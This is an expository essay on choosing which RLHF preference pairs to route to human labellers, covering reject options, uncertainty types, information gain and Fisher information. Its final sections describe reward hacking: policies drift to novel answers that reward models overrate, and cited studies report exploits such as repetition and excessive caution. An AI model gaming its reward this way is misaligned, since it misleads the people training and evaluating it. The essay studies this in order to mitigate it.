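# Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection: deciding which preference pairs to send to humans

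## Two reasons for a reward model to abstain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to what people want from it. Developers collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody will ever read, and its errors pass into the policy. Human labels remain expensive, so developers have to decide which comparisons people should still make.

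A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison for two reasons. People may disagree about which answer is better, so there is no settled verdict to predict. Or the answers may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case people might readily agree if asked. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, identifies both sources of uncertainty and notes that existing methods handle them in isolation. An appealing rule of thumb is to collect human labels for the second kind of comparison rather than the first. Applying or testing that rule requires telling the two kinds apart, a distinction statisticians were drawing long before language models existed.

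### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. First, the language model learns to imitate answers written by people. Next, annotators compare answers written by models, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, and developers fit the reward model to these comparisons. In practice, the reward model is a pretrained language model whose final output layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable by maximising the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model being trained, called the policy, departs from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy may drift far away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

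Much of this work is offline: developers collect the comparisons once, from fixed policies, and never return for more. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, contrast it with an online version that runs in rounds:

1. The current policy receives a prompt and writes two answers.
2. A person says which answer is better, and the comparison joins the dataset.
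3. Developers refit the reward model to the enlarged dataset.
4. They update the policy against the new reward model, and the next round begins with the new policy.

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate answers. In Li and Yan's formal version, every pair goes to the human judge. In practice, a policy can generate far more pairs than people can read, so a system needs a routing rule that decides whether to accept the reward model's ranking of each pair or escalate the pair to a human or a stronger, more expensive judge.

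The loop also produces unfamiliar answers. After people compare the policy's answers in the second step, training in the fourth step changes the policy, pushing it towards whatever scores well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the well-known result that the policy can move into regions outside the training distribution where scores are high but the answers are no better.

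### From a reward difference to a probability

Reward models mostly rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer to a prompt a reward, written r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 annotators should choose A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of zero gives 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons therefore cannot show an absolute level of reward. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

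A predicted probability of 0.5 is hard to interpret. The pair may be a near-tie, where most annotators find the two answers about equally good. It may divide annotators, with half firmly for A and half firmly for B. Or the reward model may have seen nothing like either answer, and the two scores happen to be close. In that last case, the scores could just as easily have been three points apart, and the formula would have returned 0.95 with no more evidence.

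*RewardUQ* (2026) traces this defect to standard reward models making only point predictions, which leave out the uncertainty from training on a finite dataset. An uncertainty-aware reward model adds an upper and a lower bound, which can differ widely between two pairs that both have a predicted preference probability of 0.5. If the bounds place the reward difference between −0.2 and 0.2, the probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and an even split among annotators is a reasonable prediction. If they place it between −3 and 3, the probability could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95.

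### Chow's rule

The reject option comes from pattern recognition, where a program that reads printed characters can leave a smudged one to a clerk. C. K. Chow gave the classic treatment in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it has an expected error of 1 − p. Under Chow's rule, the program should abstain whenever this exceeds the penalty for abstaining, with the penalty for an error set to 1.

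*Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) reproduces the argument for this threshold. Suppose a program rejects every case whose chance of error is above t, which gives an error rate e(t) and a rejection rate r(t). If a rejection is β times as bad as an error, the quantity to minimize is e(t) + β·r(t). Raising t slightly makes the program accept cases whose chance of error is almost exactly t. Each newly accepted case removes one rejection, which lowers the total by β, and adds t errors on average, which raises it by t. Raising t therefore helps only while t is below β, so the best threshold is t = β.

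*On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.3, where the program assigns a class only when that class has a probability above 0.7. The same threshold can be applied to preference pairs, where the two classes are "A is better" and "B is better". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85. A pair with a difference of 1 would therefore not need a human label, while a pair with a difference of 0.5 (a probability of 0.62) would go to a person. If a human label costs more than half as much as an error, the rule never sends any pair to a person, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

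Teams that train language models know how many labels they can buy per round more often than they know the cost of a wrong verdict. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes a budgeted version alongside the cost-based one. It fixes the coverage, the share of cases the model must decide by itself, and minimises the error on those cases. In practice, one ranks held-out cases by confidence and sets the threshold at the percentile that gives the required coverage. The choice of confidence score seems to matter less than one might expect. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner.

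Two of Chow's assumptions fit reward models poorly. The first is that the class probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a reward model's estimates are likely to be worst on answers far from its training data. The second is that rejection carries a fixed penalty and then settles the matter. The clerk can usually read the smudged character, but when a pair divides people evenly, an annotator's label records only one opinion, and another annotator might well choose the opposite. Chow's rule sends these pairs to humans first, regardless of how useful their labels are.

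### Distance rejection

Chow also assumed that every class was known in advance. Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson dropped this assumption in 1993. They called Chow's kind of abstention an ambiguity reject and added a distance reject, for a case so far from the training examples that it probably belongs to none of the known classes. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit them as the first to set a threshold on the mixture density, which measures how thickly the training examples of all classes together lie around a given point. The program abstains where the density falls below the threshold. Dalitz describes a simpler version that abstains when the average distance from the new case to its k nearest training examples is too large.

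The second test is necessary because class probabilities must add up to one, even for a point far from all the data. Such a point often gets most of its probability on a single class, so Chow's rule catches outliers only by accident. Preference probabilities have the same weakness. The probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to one whatever the answers contain, so two gibberish answers whose rewards differ by 3 easily pass Chow's test.

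Boatas and colleagues faced this problem with catalytic converters in cars. They had sensor patterns from a fresh converter and from one that had aged to the legal emission limit, but converters in between, or worse than the limit, were too expensive to produce for training. Ordinary distance rejection flagged both missing kinds as unknown without distinguishing them, although a half-worn converter is still good and a ruined one is not. To tell them apart, they had to add separate rejection regions on each side of the "bad" class. Similarly, a policy's answer that is unlike anything in the training data may exploit the reward model, or it may be better than any answer the annotators saw.

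### Ambiguity and novelty in the survey definitions

The most careful modern definitions are those of Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey that they revised in 2023. They start from a standard decomposition of a predictor's expected squared error at a single input:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

For a preference pair, let the label be 1 if an annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise, and let the prediction be the reward model's probability for A. Noise is the variance of the label, which is 0.25 when annotators split evenly and about 0.05 when 95% of them agree. The other two terms describe a hypothetical set of reward models, each fitted to a different training set that the developers might have collected. Bias is the gap between the average prediction of these models and the true share of annotators who choose A. Variance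 is the spread of the predictions around their average. Three models that all predict 0.5 have zero variance, while three that predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same average but a variance of about 0.11.

In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues call it ambiguity rejection when a model abstains because noise or bias is high, and novelty rejection when it abstains because variance is high, which happens where similar training examples are missing. They illustrate novelty with a sleep-stage classifier that was trained only on adults and was right 77.7% of the time on adults but 66.8% on children. An outlier detector rejected most of the children's recordings. They write that such gaps can arise when the training sample leaves out part of the population, when a class is so rare that the model ignores it, or when a new distribution appears after training, through drift or an adversary trying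 to mislead the model. Optimising a policy is an example of the last case, because the policy drifts towards the reward model's mistakes as readily as towards better answers.

Ambiguity rejection in this sense covers much more than disagreement among annotators, because some of the noise can come from missing information. Suppose a reward model receives only the first thousand words of each answer, and one of two long reports contradicts itself on the last page. Annotators who read to the end agree completely on which report is better, but the label looks random given only the text the model receives.

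A reward model can also err because of bias, when its form is too simple to use the information it has. Suppose people prefer a 100-word summary to both a 10-word one and a 1,000-word one. A reward that only rises or only falls with length must get one of these comparisons wrong, however many labels it is trained on.

Large networks avoid that problem, but the Bradley-Terry formula adds another restriction because it gives each answer a single number. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three numbers can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a preference probability of 0.5 for every pair, although the true majority is two to one.

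It is therefore safer to distinguish contested pairs from ambiguity rejection. A pair is contested if competent annotators would keep disagreeing about it no matter how many were asked. Ambiguity rejection is something a model does, and a contested pair is only one possible reason for it. A reward model's output may also stay near 0.5 because the input was truncated or the formula is inadequate, even if people agree.

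### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most recent work on the subject uses the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty instead. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more data of the same kind, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and more data could remove it. The terms roughly match the two rejections. Contested pairs carry aleatoric uncertainty and call for ambiguity rejection, while novel outputs carry epistemic uncertainty and call for novelty rejection. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), reward models that output a variance along with the score capture aleatoric uncertainty, and Bayesian reward models, which keep a distribution over their weights, capture epistemic uncertainty.

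Bias is an exception to this match between kinds of rejection and kinds of uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues class it as epistemic, since a richer family of models would reduce it, but still put it under ambiguity rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana use narrower categories, matching ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty alone and novelty rejection to uncertainty about the model's parameters. They treat uncertainty about the right form of model separately, and their remedy for it is to switch to another model. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that researchers disagree about how to classify bias. Some call it aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within the chosen class of models, while others reject that label because a better class would remove it. For someone spending a labelling budget, the dispute is mostly about terminology, because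 more labels of the same kind will not remove the bias in either case.

What counts as noise also depends on the information available to the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that noise that is irreducible in one model can be predictable in a richer one, though radioactive decay is among the exceptions. If annotators in two countries differ over how formal a reply should be, a reward model given only the text must treat the difference as chance. If it were also given the annotator's country, it could predict much of the difference.

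The most cited definition of epistemic uncertainty, from Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal in 2017, treats it as reducible, describing it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that this definition doesn't specify where the data come from. Some uncertainty remains no matter how much data comes from one source, but a single sample from another source removes it. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove.

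More data of the same kind often does little to reduce a reward model's uncertainty about novel outputs. A million further comparisons between the old policy's answers may barely reduce its uncertainty about a style of answer that the policy adopted last week, whereas a few comparisons in the new style might. If "more data of the same kind" is read literally, this uncertainty would count as aleatoric, which is plainly not what anyone intends. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends replacing the two-way scheme with one that starts from the decision at hand and its losses. That may be the better foundation in the long run, but the two terms are still useful for preference pairs as long as one states which model and which source of data they refer to.

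Hendrickx and colleagues describe high ambiguity and high novelty as mutually exclusive. Their formula does not require this, since all the terms of a sum can be large together. For preference pairs the separation would be artificial, because ambiguity depends on whether people disagree and novelty depends on what is in the training data. The two can therefore occur in any combination, as the table shows. The table's uncontested and familiar pair is Liu and colleagues' running example and comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The other three pairs are hypothetical.

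| | Familiar answers | Novel answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not contested** | A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. | A user asks for the sum of two numbers. One answer gives the correct sum. The other gives a wrong sum and then repeats, two hundred times, that experts have verified it, a pattern absent from the training data. |
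| **Contested** | A user asks whether to tell a friend that her partner is unfaithful. One answer advises telling her, the other advises staying out of it. Both are well written and of an ordinary kind. | A user asks for a bedtime story. One answer is a plain tale. The other is a story told entirely through invented footnotes, a form absent from the training data, which half the readers love and half find tiresome. |

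## What one more human label teaches

Chow's rule ranks preference pairs by how likely the reward model is to get them wrong. Someone who can buy a fixed number of labels instead needs to rank pairs by how much the reward model would learn from each label. The two rankings can differ greatly. For example, nobody can predict the next toss of a coin known to be fair, but watching that toss teaches nothing about the coin.

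### Information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty here is entropy. For a comparison that answer A wins with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p).

The entropy of a label peaks at 1 bit when p, the probability that the annotator prefers the first response, is 0.5. It falls to 0.29 bits when p is 0.95 or 0.05, and to zero when the outcome is certain. The parameters of a reward model (the numbers that training adjusts) also have an entropy if we assign a probability to each plausible setting. The information gain from a label is the parameters' current entropy minus their expected entropy after the label arrives. We use the expected entropy because we don't know in advance which answer the annotator will choose.

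Computing this directly is hopeless for a large network. With 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible labels for each, it would take 20,000 refits, each followed by an entropy calculation over millions or billions of parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided the problem with a rearrangement. Knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the parameters by exactly as much as knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. The second quantity needs only predictions:

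information gain = H(average p) − average H(p),

where both averages run over the plausible parameter settings. The first term is the total predictive entropy. The second, the expected entropy, is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if someone revealed the right parameters, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference measures epistemic uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues named the score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because it is high where individual settings make confident predictions that contradict one another.

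An ensemble of separately trained reward models can represent the plausible settings. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses such an ensemble to apply the formula to Bradley-Terry reward models. Fine-tuning a whole language model several times takes too much compute, so the ensemble is made of small networks that all take the features of one frozen language model as input.

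Suppose an ensemble has four equally credible members, and all four predict that A wins with probability 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose the members predict 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The average and the total entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is about 0.29 bits, so the gain is about 0.71 bits.

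The original definition gives the same figure. With four equally credible members, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which one is right. If an annotator chooses A, Bayes' rule raises each member that predicted 0.95 from 25% to 47.5% and lowers each of the others to 2.5%. That leaves 1.29 bits, a drop of 0.71. When all four members predict 0.5, either label leaves every member at 25%.

Choosing the pairs with the highest total entropy would treat these two cases as equal. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this method keeps returning to noisy points near the decision boundary, and that it matches BALD only where the labels contain no noise. Preference labels are noisy, and Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. In simulations by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*,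 an entropy-based rule recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise, but another rule did better at the highest noise levels.

Counting the members' votes can't replace the formula either. Members at 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 split two against two, just like the confident members above, but the gain from a label is 0.0003 bits.

### Counting labels on a single pair

The ensemble example doesn't show how disagreement shrinks as labels come in. For a single pair, we can calculate this exactly by treating the share of people who prefer A as the only unknown. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, the starting distribution is Beta(1, 1), the simplest Beta distribution. After a votes for A and b for B, the distribution is Beta(a + 1, b + 1), and the predicted probability that the next person chooses A is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

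With no labels yet, the prediction is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Averaging H over all the equally plausible shares gives an expected entropy of 0.721 bits, so the expected information from the first label is about 0.279 bits. After five votes for each answer, the prediction is still 0.5, but the plausible shares are concentrated nearer one half. The expected entropy is now 0.942 bits, so the expected information from the next label is 0.058 bits. After 500 votes for each answer, it is 0.0007 bits, nearly 400 times less than for the first label. After the first few labels, if the votes are evenly split, the next label gives roughly 0.72/(n + 2) bits on average, where n is the number of labels so far.

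Chow's rule does not distinguish these cases, because the predicted probability is 0.5 in all of them. In this example, the value of the next label depends far more on how many labels have already been collected than on how they split. After ten votes for A and none for B, the total entropy is only 0.41 bits, but the next label is still worth 0.051 bits, compared with 0.058 after a five-five split.

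Nobody buys a thousand labels for one pair of chatbot answers. A reward model applies the same parameters to every pair, so labels on similar pairs also improve its estimate for this one. If the training data contain enough similar comparisons, the model can estimate annotators' preferences on a pair none of them has seen as precisely as on the pair with five hundred votes for each answer.

### Fisher information in the Bradley-Terry model

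A reward model predicts preferences through the reward difference d, and this brings in a complication that favours contested pairs. Fisher information measures how sharply one observation can pin down an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithm of the probability of the observed label y (1 for A, 0 for B) changes with d at the rate y − p. Fisher information is the variance of that rate, which is

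p(1 − p).

This equals the noise term in the error decomposition of Hendrickx and colleagues, so it peaks at 0.25 for an even split and is below 0.01 at p = 0.99. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, which reveals little about the strength of either. If the true difference in strength is 4 instead of 3, the stronger player's chance of winning rises from 0.953 to 0.982, and one game is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases. If the difference is 1 instead of 0, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so one game is more informative.

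The same factor determines how much a label changes the model. In the update rule of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), it multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, so a label has almost no effect when one answer's reward is much higher than the other's.

Fisher information alone says nothing about what the model has already learnt. For that one needs v, the current variance of the reward difference, which is large when the plausible parameter settings give very different values of d. If the uncertainty about d is roughly Gaussian, its precision is 1/v, and a label adds p(1 − p) to the precision. The new variance is therefore v / (1 + p(1 − p)v). The entropy of a Gaussian falls by half a bit each time its variance halves, so

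information gain ≈ ½·log2(1 + p(1 − p)v).

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, give the general version, in which matrices replace the single variance. They warn that the Gaussian approximation can be arbitrarily bad, for example when there is too little data.

The table applies the formula to two pairs, one with an estimated difference of 0 (p = 0.5) and one with an estimated difference of 3 (p is about 0.95). The true difference probably lies within about 3 points of the estimate when the variance is 2.25, and within 0.2 points when it is 0.01. The exact columns come from integrating the BALD formula numerically over the Gaussian. All gains are in bits.

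| Variance v | Even pair, approximate | Even pair, exact | Lopsided pair, approximate | Lopsided pair, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

An even split is worth labelling only while v is large, because labelling it adds almost no information once v is small. The approximation is good for small v but exaggerates the even pair's advantage for large v. At a variance of 2.25, it gives an advantage of more than four to one, while the exact advantage is a little over two to one. Above a variance of 12, its estimate for an even pair exceeds 1 bit, the most information a yes-or-no label can provide. The most novel outputs are likely to have the largest variances, so computing BALD directly from an ensemble is safer for them.

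The formula also explains the ten-to-nothing vote. A reward difference of 3 fits unanimous votes about as well as a difference of 6, so the variance of the reward difference is still about 1.7 after the vote, compared with 0.36 after a five-five split. This larger variance makes up for the smaller p(1 − p).

Novelty enters the formula through v. Shen and colleagues work with the last layer of a reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Each labelled pair adds information in the direction of its feature difference, in proportion to p(1 − p). A new pair has a large v when its feature difference points in a direction that few earlier pairs covered. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) leaves out p(1 − p) and ranks pairs only by a measure of uncertainty about the reward difference, so it favours pairs unlike those already labelled.

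Because v changes with every label, scores computed one pair at a time cannot simply be summed over a batch. For ten near-copies of an even pair with a variance of 2.25, the approximation gives 0.32 bits each, or 3.2 bits in total. Labeling all ten adds 2.5 to the precision, which yields only about 1.4 bits. Melo and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier attempts to use BALD on preference data to this kind of redundancy. Shen and colleagues score the whole batch together, using the determinant of its Fisher information matrix, so a near-copy adds little to the score.

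### Do contested pairs waste labels?

Labels are wasted on pairs whose reward difference the model already estimates precisely. The rule of thumb that labels on contested pairs are mostly wasted therefore holds only once the model has learnt, from the pair itself or from similar ones, that people split on it. Until then, labels on a contested pair are valuable, and at every variance in the table they teach more than labels on a lopsided pair. Labels on pairs where people agree can be just as wasteful. At a variance of 0.01, a label on the lopsided pair teaches about a fifth as much as one on the even pair.

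A small variance is therefore a good reason to withhold a label. A predicted probability of 0.5 is not, because an escalation rule that discards every pair near 0.5 also discards those with large variances, which are the most informative pairs of all. This applies both to near-ties and to pairs that divide people sharply, since the Bradley-Terry formula gives both a reward difference near zero.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, go further and argue that humans should label near-ties first. Their goal is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair, which requires only the sign of the reward difference. Suppose the plausible differences run from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.5 to 0.5 for another. The first range is four times as wide, but answer A has the higher reward throughout it, so a label could change the prediction only for the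 second pair. Their method therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward difference. Information gain depends on where the range lies relative to zero only through p.

This is the strongest case for labelling near-ties, but it depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun assume that no pair is exactly tied, and the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better rises steeply as a pair gets closer to a tie. A bound derived in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) implies that deciding whether a reward difference is +0.2 or −0.2, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 82 labels. Deciding between +2 and −2 takes at least two. If the reward model only has to steer a policy towards better answers, 82 labels is a lot to use on two answers that are almost equally good.

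Xing also describes even splits that give no information, whatever the variance. If one of two fluent medical answers has a wrong dose in its ninth paragraph, annotators who skim will split evenly, although careful readers would all choose the other answer. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close". In his model, an attention factor β multiplies the reward difference before the annotator chooses, and the Fisher information becomes β²·p(1 − p). Near an even split, halving the attention cuts the information from a label to a quarter. At β = 0 the label is a coin toss, with a full bit of entropy and no information about which answer is better. Votes alone cannot distinguish a small difference from one that annotators mostly missed, so a reward model fitted to them may become confident that the two answers are equally good. The rule of thumb is right that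 more of the same labels would be wasted here, but the remedy is more careful reading, since competent annotators with enough time would agree.

### Expected error reduction

Information gain is also flawed, because it values all knowledge about the parameters equally, whether or not that knowledge affects a prediction that matters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A flexible model is learning a curve, and only its predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 matter. Someone measures the curve at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve increases without limit, while the information gained about the stretch from 0 to 1 shrinks to zero. BALD tends to choose such remote points because uncertainty is greatest far from the data. In the paper's simulation with a pool of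 100,000 unlabelled inputs, BALD did much worse than choosing at random.

Expected error reduction, which Nicholas Roy and Andrew McCallum proposed in 2001, counts what a label teaches about other inputs. It relies on regret, a predictor's expected loss at an input minus that of the best possible predictor. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write it in a form that amounts to four steps:

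1. Take a candidate pair and one of its two possible labels.
2. Retrain the model with that label added.
3. Measure how much the regret falls, averaged over the inputs that the model will actually have to judge.
4. Average the result over the two labels, weighted by their probabilities.

They also show that BALD equals the expected regret at the candidate pair when the loss is the logarithmic one used to fit reward models. BALD therefore measures how wrong the model probably is about this pair, while expected error reduction measures how much labelling the pair is expected to reduce the model's error on this and all other pairs. The difference matters in practice, because on a suite of image datasets with many labels per image, Paplhám and colleagues found that labelling the inputs with the highest true regret was generally no better than labelling at random.

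Retraining for every candidate and every label takes too much compute, but an ensemble avoids the need for it. Bickford Smith and colleagues' version, the expected predictive information gain, measures how much labelling a candidate pair would reduce the entropy of the label on a randomly drawn target pair. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by David MacKay in 1992 and also favours information about predictions over information about parameters.

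In the earlier example, the four members predicted that A would win with probability 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. If the target is a second pair of exactly the same kind, the probability that A wins both comparisons is the average of the squared predictions, about 0.45. If A wins the first, its predicted chance in the second therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.905. The entropy of the second label drops from 1 bit to 0.45, a gain of 0.55 bits, without any retraining.

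The average gain from a label also depends on how often that kind of pair occurs. Suppose this kind of pair is the wrong sum padded with two hundred assurances that experts have verified it, that it makes up one comparison in 100,000, and that its label gives no information about any other kind. Averaged over all comparisons, the gain is 0.0000055 bits. Suppose a second kind makes up a tenth of all comparisons, and the members predict 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 for it. BALD gives this common pair 0.03 bits, about a twenty-fifth of its score for the strange one. One label on the common kind reduces the entropy of the next such label by only 0.0012 bits, but averaged over all comparisons the gain is 0.00012 bits, about twenty times as much as for the strange pair.

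A strange and rare output thus scores low if its label helps the reward model judge only that output, but it can score high if the label also helps with others. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that an unusual input may share features with common ones, so its label can be quite informative about theirs. If training on the padded sum's label also led the reward model to give less credit to unsupported appeals to experts, it would affect the scores of thousands of ordinary answers.

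Both calculations depend on which comparisons one averages over. A fixed test set is a reasonable choice for an image classifier, but a policy's outputs drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scored the padded sum highly, and pairs of this kind grew from one comparison in 100,000 to one in ten, the same label would be worth 10,000 times as much, 0.055 bits instead of 0.0000055. A rule that averages over last month's outputs would have ranked the pair near the bottom.

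## Why reward errors on novel outputs do more damage

The padded sum became worth labelling once the policy began to write it often. Training makes this likely, because answers that the reward model scores too low drop out, while those it scores too high are likely to win. Selecting for high scores therefore favours the answers that the reward model overrates most, and its errors are usually largest on answers unlike the training data.

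### The best of a hundred answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 100 and all the answers are equally good, with a true reward of zero. Ninety are familiar, and the reward model's errors on them are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are novel, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.0. The errors average zero in both groups, so the reward model does not favour novel answers on average.

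The highest of the ninety familiar scores is about 0.25 on average. A single novel answer scores below 0.25 with probability 0.6, so the probability that all ten do is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. A novel answer therefore gets the top score more than 99% of the time. That score averages about 1.5, and all of it is error because the true reward is zero. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example.

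| Change to the example | How often a novel answer wins | Average overstatement of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 1.54 |
| Exact scores for all 90 familiar answers | 99.9% | 1.54 |
| Error on the ten novel answers reduced to 0.1 | 10% | 0.25 |
| One novel answer instead of ten | 40% | 0.54 |

Using labels to reduce the error on the novel answers to the familiar level would remove about five sixths of the overstatement, even though removing every error on the ninety familiar answers would not change it.

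So far the errors have done no harm, because the answers are equally good. Now suppose the novel answers are one point worse than the familiar ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of people would prefer a familiar answer to a novel one, but the reward model still gives a novel answer the top score about two times in three. The returned answer therefore has an average true reward of −0.67. Picking one of the hundred answers at random would give an average of −0.1, so using the reward model here is worse than not having one.

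### The cost of errors on contested pairs

A wrong verdict on a pair can make the policy's answer worse by at most the true difference between the two answers. In a near-tie where one answer is better by 0.1, even a huge error can only make the policy write the answer that is 0.1 worse, and few readers would notice.

Errors can do more harm on a pair that strongly divides people, even though its reward difference is also zero. Suppose half of the readers prefer answer A by 4 points and the other half prefer B by 4 points, so that 98% of each group would choose its preferred answer. A small error in the reward model is then enough to determine which answer the policy learns to write, and the group that prefers the other answer gets one it rates 4 points lower. Averaged over all readers, the loss is 2 points compared with giving everyone the answer they prefer. If each group's preference were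 only 0.2 points, the average loss would be 0.1 points. When the same error recurs across many prompts, the same people may get the answer they like less every time.

Another vote would not remove this loss, because it comes from giving both groups the same answer. Ignoring contested pairs therefore does little harm when they are near-ties, but may do much more when people are strongly divided.

### Evidence that training produces novel answers

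The best-of-100 example assumed that one answer in ten was novel. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how that share changes during training. Instead of paying human judges, Dai and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on them to predict its preferences. Each proxy also learnt to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training answers. Dai and colleagues call an answer unsupported if it contains any token to which this predictor gives a negligible probability (below one in 10,000 in their implementation). They then trained a policy against the proxy, with no penalty for departing from the starting model, and kept all the answers the policy wrote.

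The share of unsupported answers rose during training. To test the proxy's accuracy on these answers, Dai and colleagues paired each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and measured how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the pair the same way. In three runs with different random seeds, the two models agreed on 76%, 72% and 75% of the supported pairs, but on only 58%, 62% and 59% of the unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

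Novelty and error can rise together without novelty causing the damage. Dai and colleagues also trained a policy under a constraint that assigned a very low value to unsupported tokens. Those tokens stayed rare, and the gold reward kept rising, whereas under ordinary training it eventually fell. In a separate test judged by the language model GPT-4o, the ordinarily trained policy was slightly better than the starting model at step 79 but worse at step 158. The constrained policy was still improving at step 158, when it beat the starting model in 62% of comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that novelty matters, but the constraint also stopped answers from growing towards the maximum length, as they did under ordinary training, and some of the benefit may have come from that.

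Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for drift in a reward model's internal representation of answers. They trained the reward model to compress each answer, keeping what helps predict preferences and discarding the rest. They located the starting policy's answers in this compressed space and counted a later answer as an outlier if a starting answer had less than a 1% chance of lying that far out. Separately, GPT-4 flagged answers that used known ways of exploiting a reward model, such as repetition, missing the question and excessive caution.

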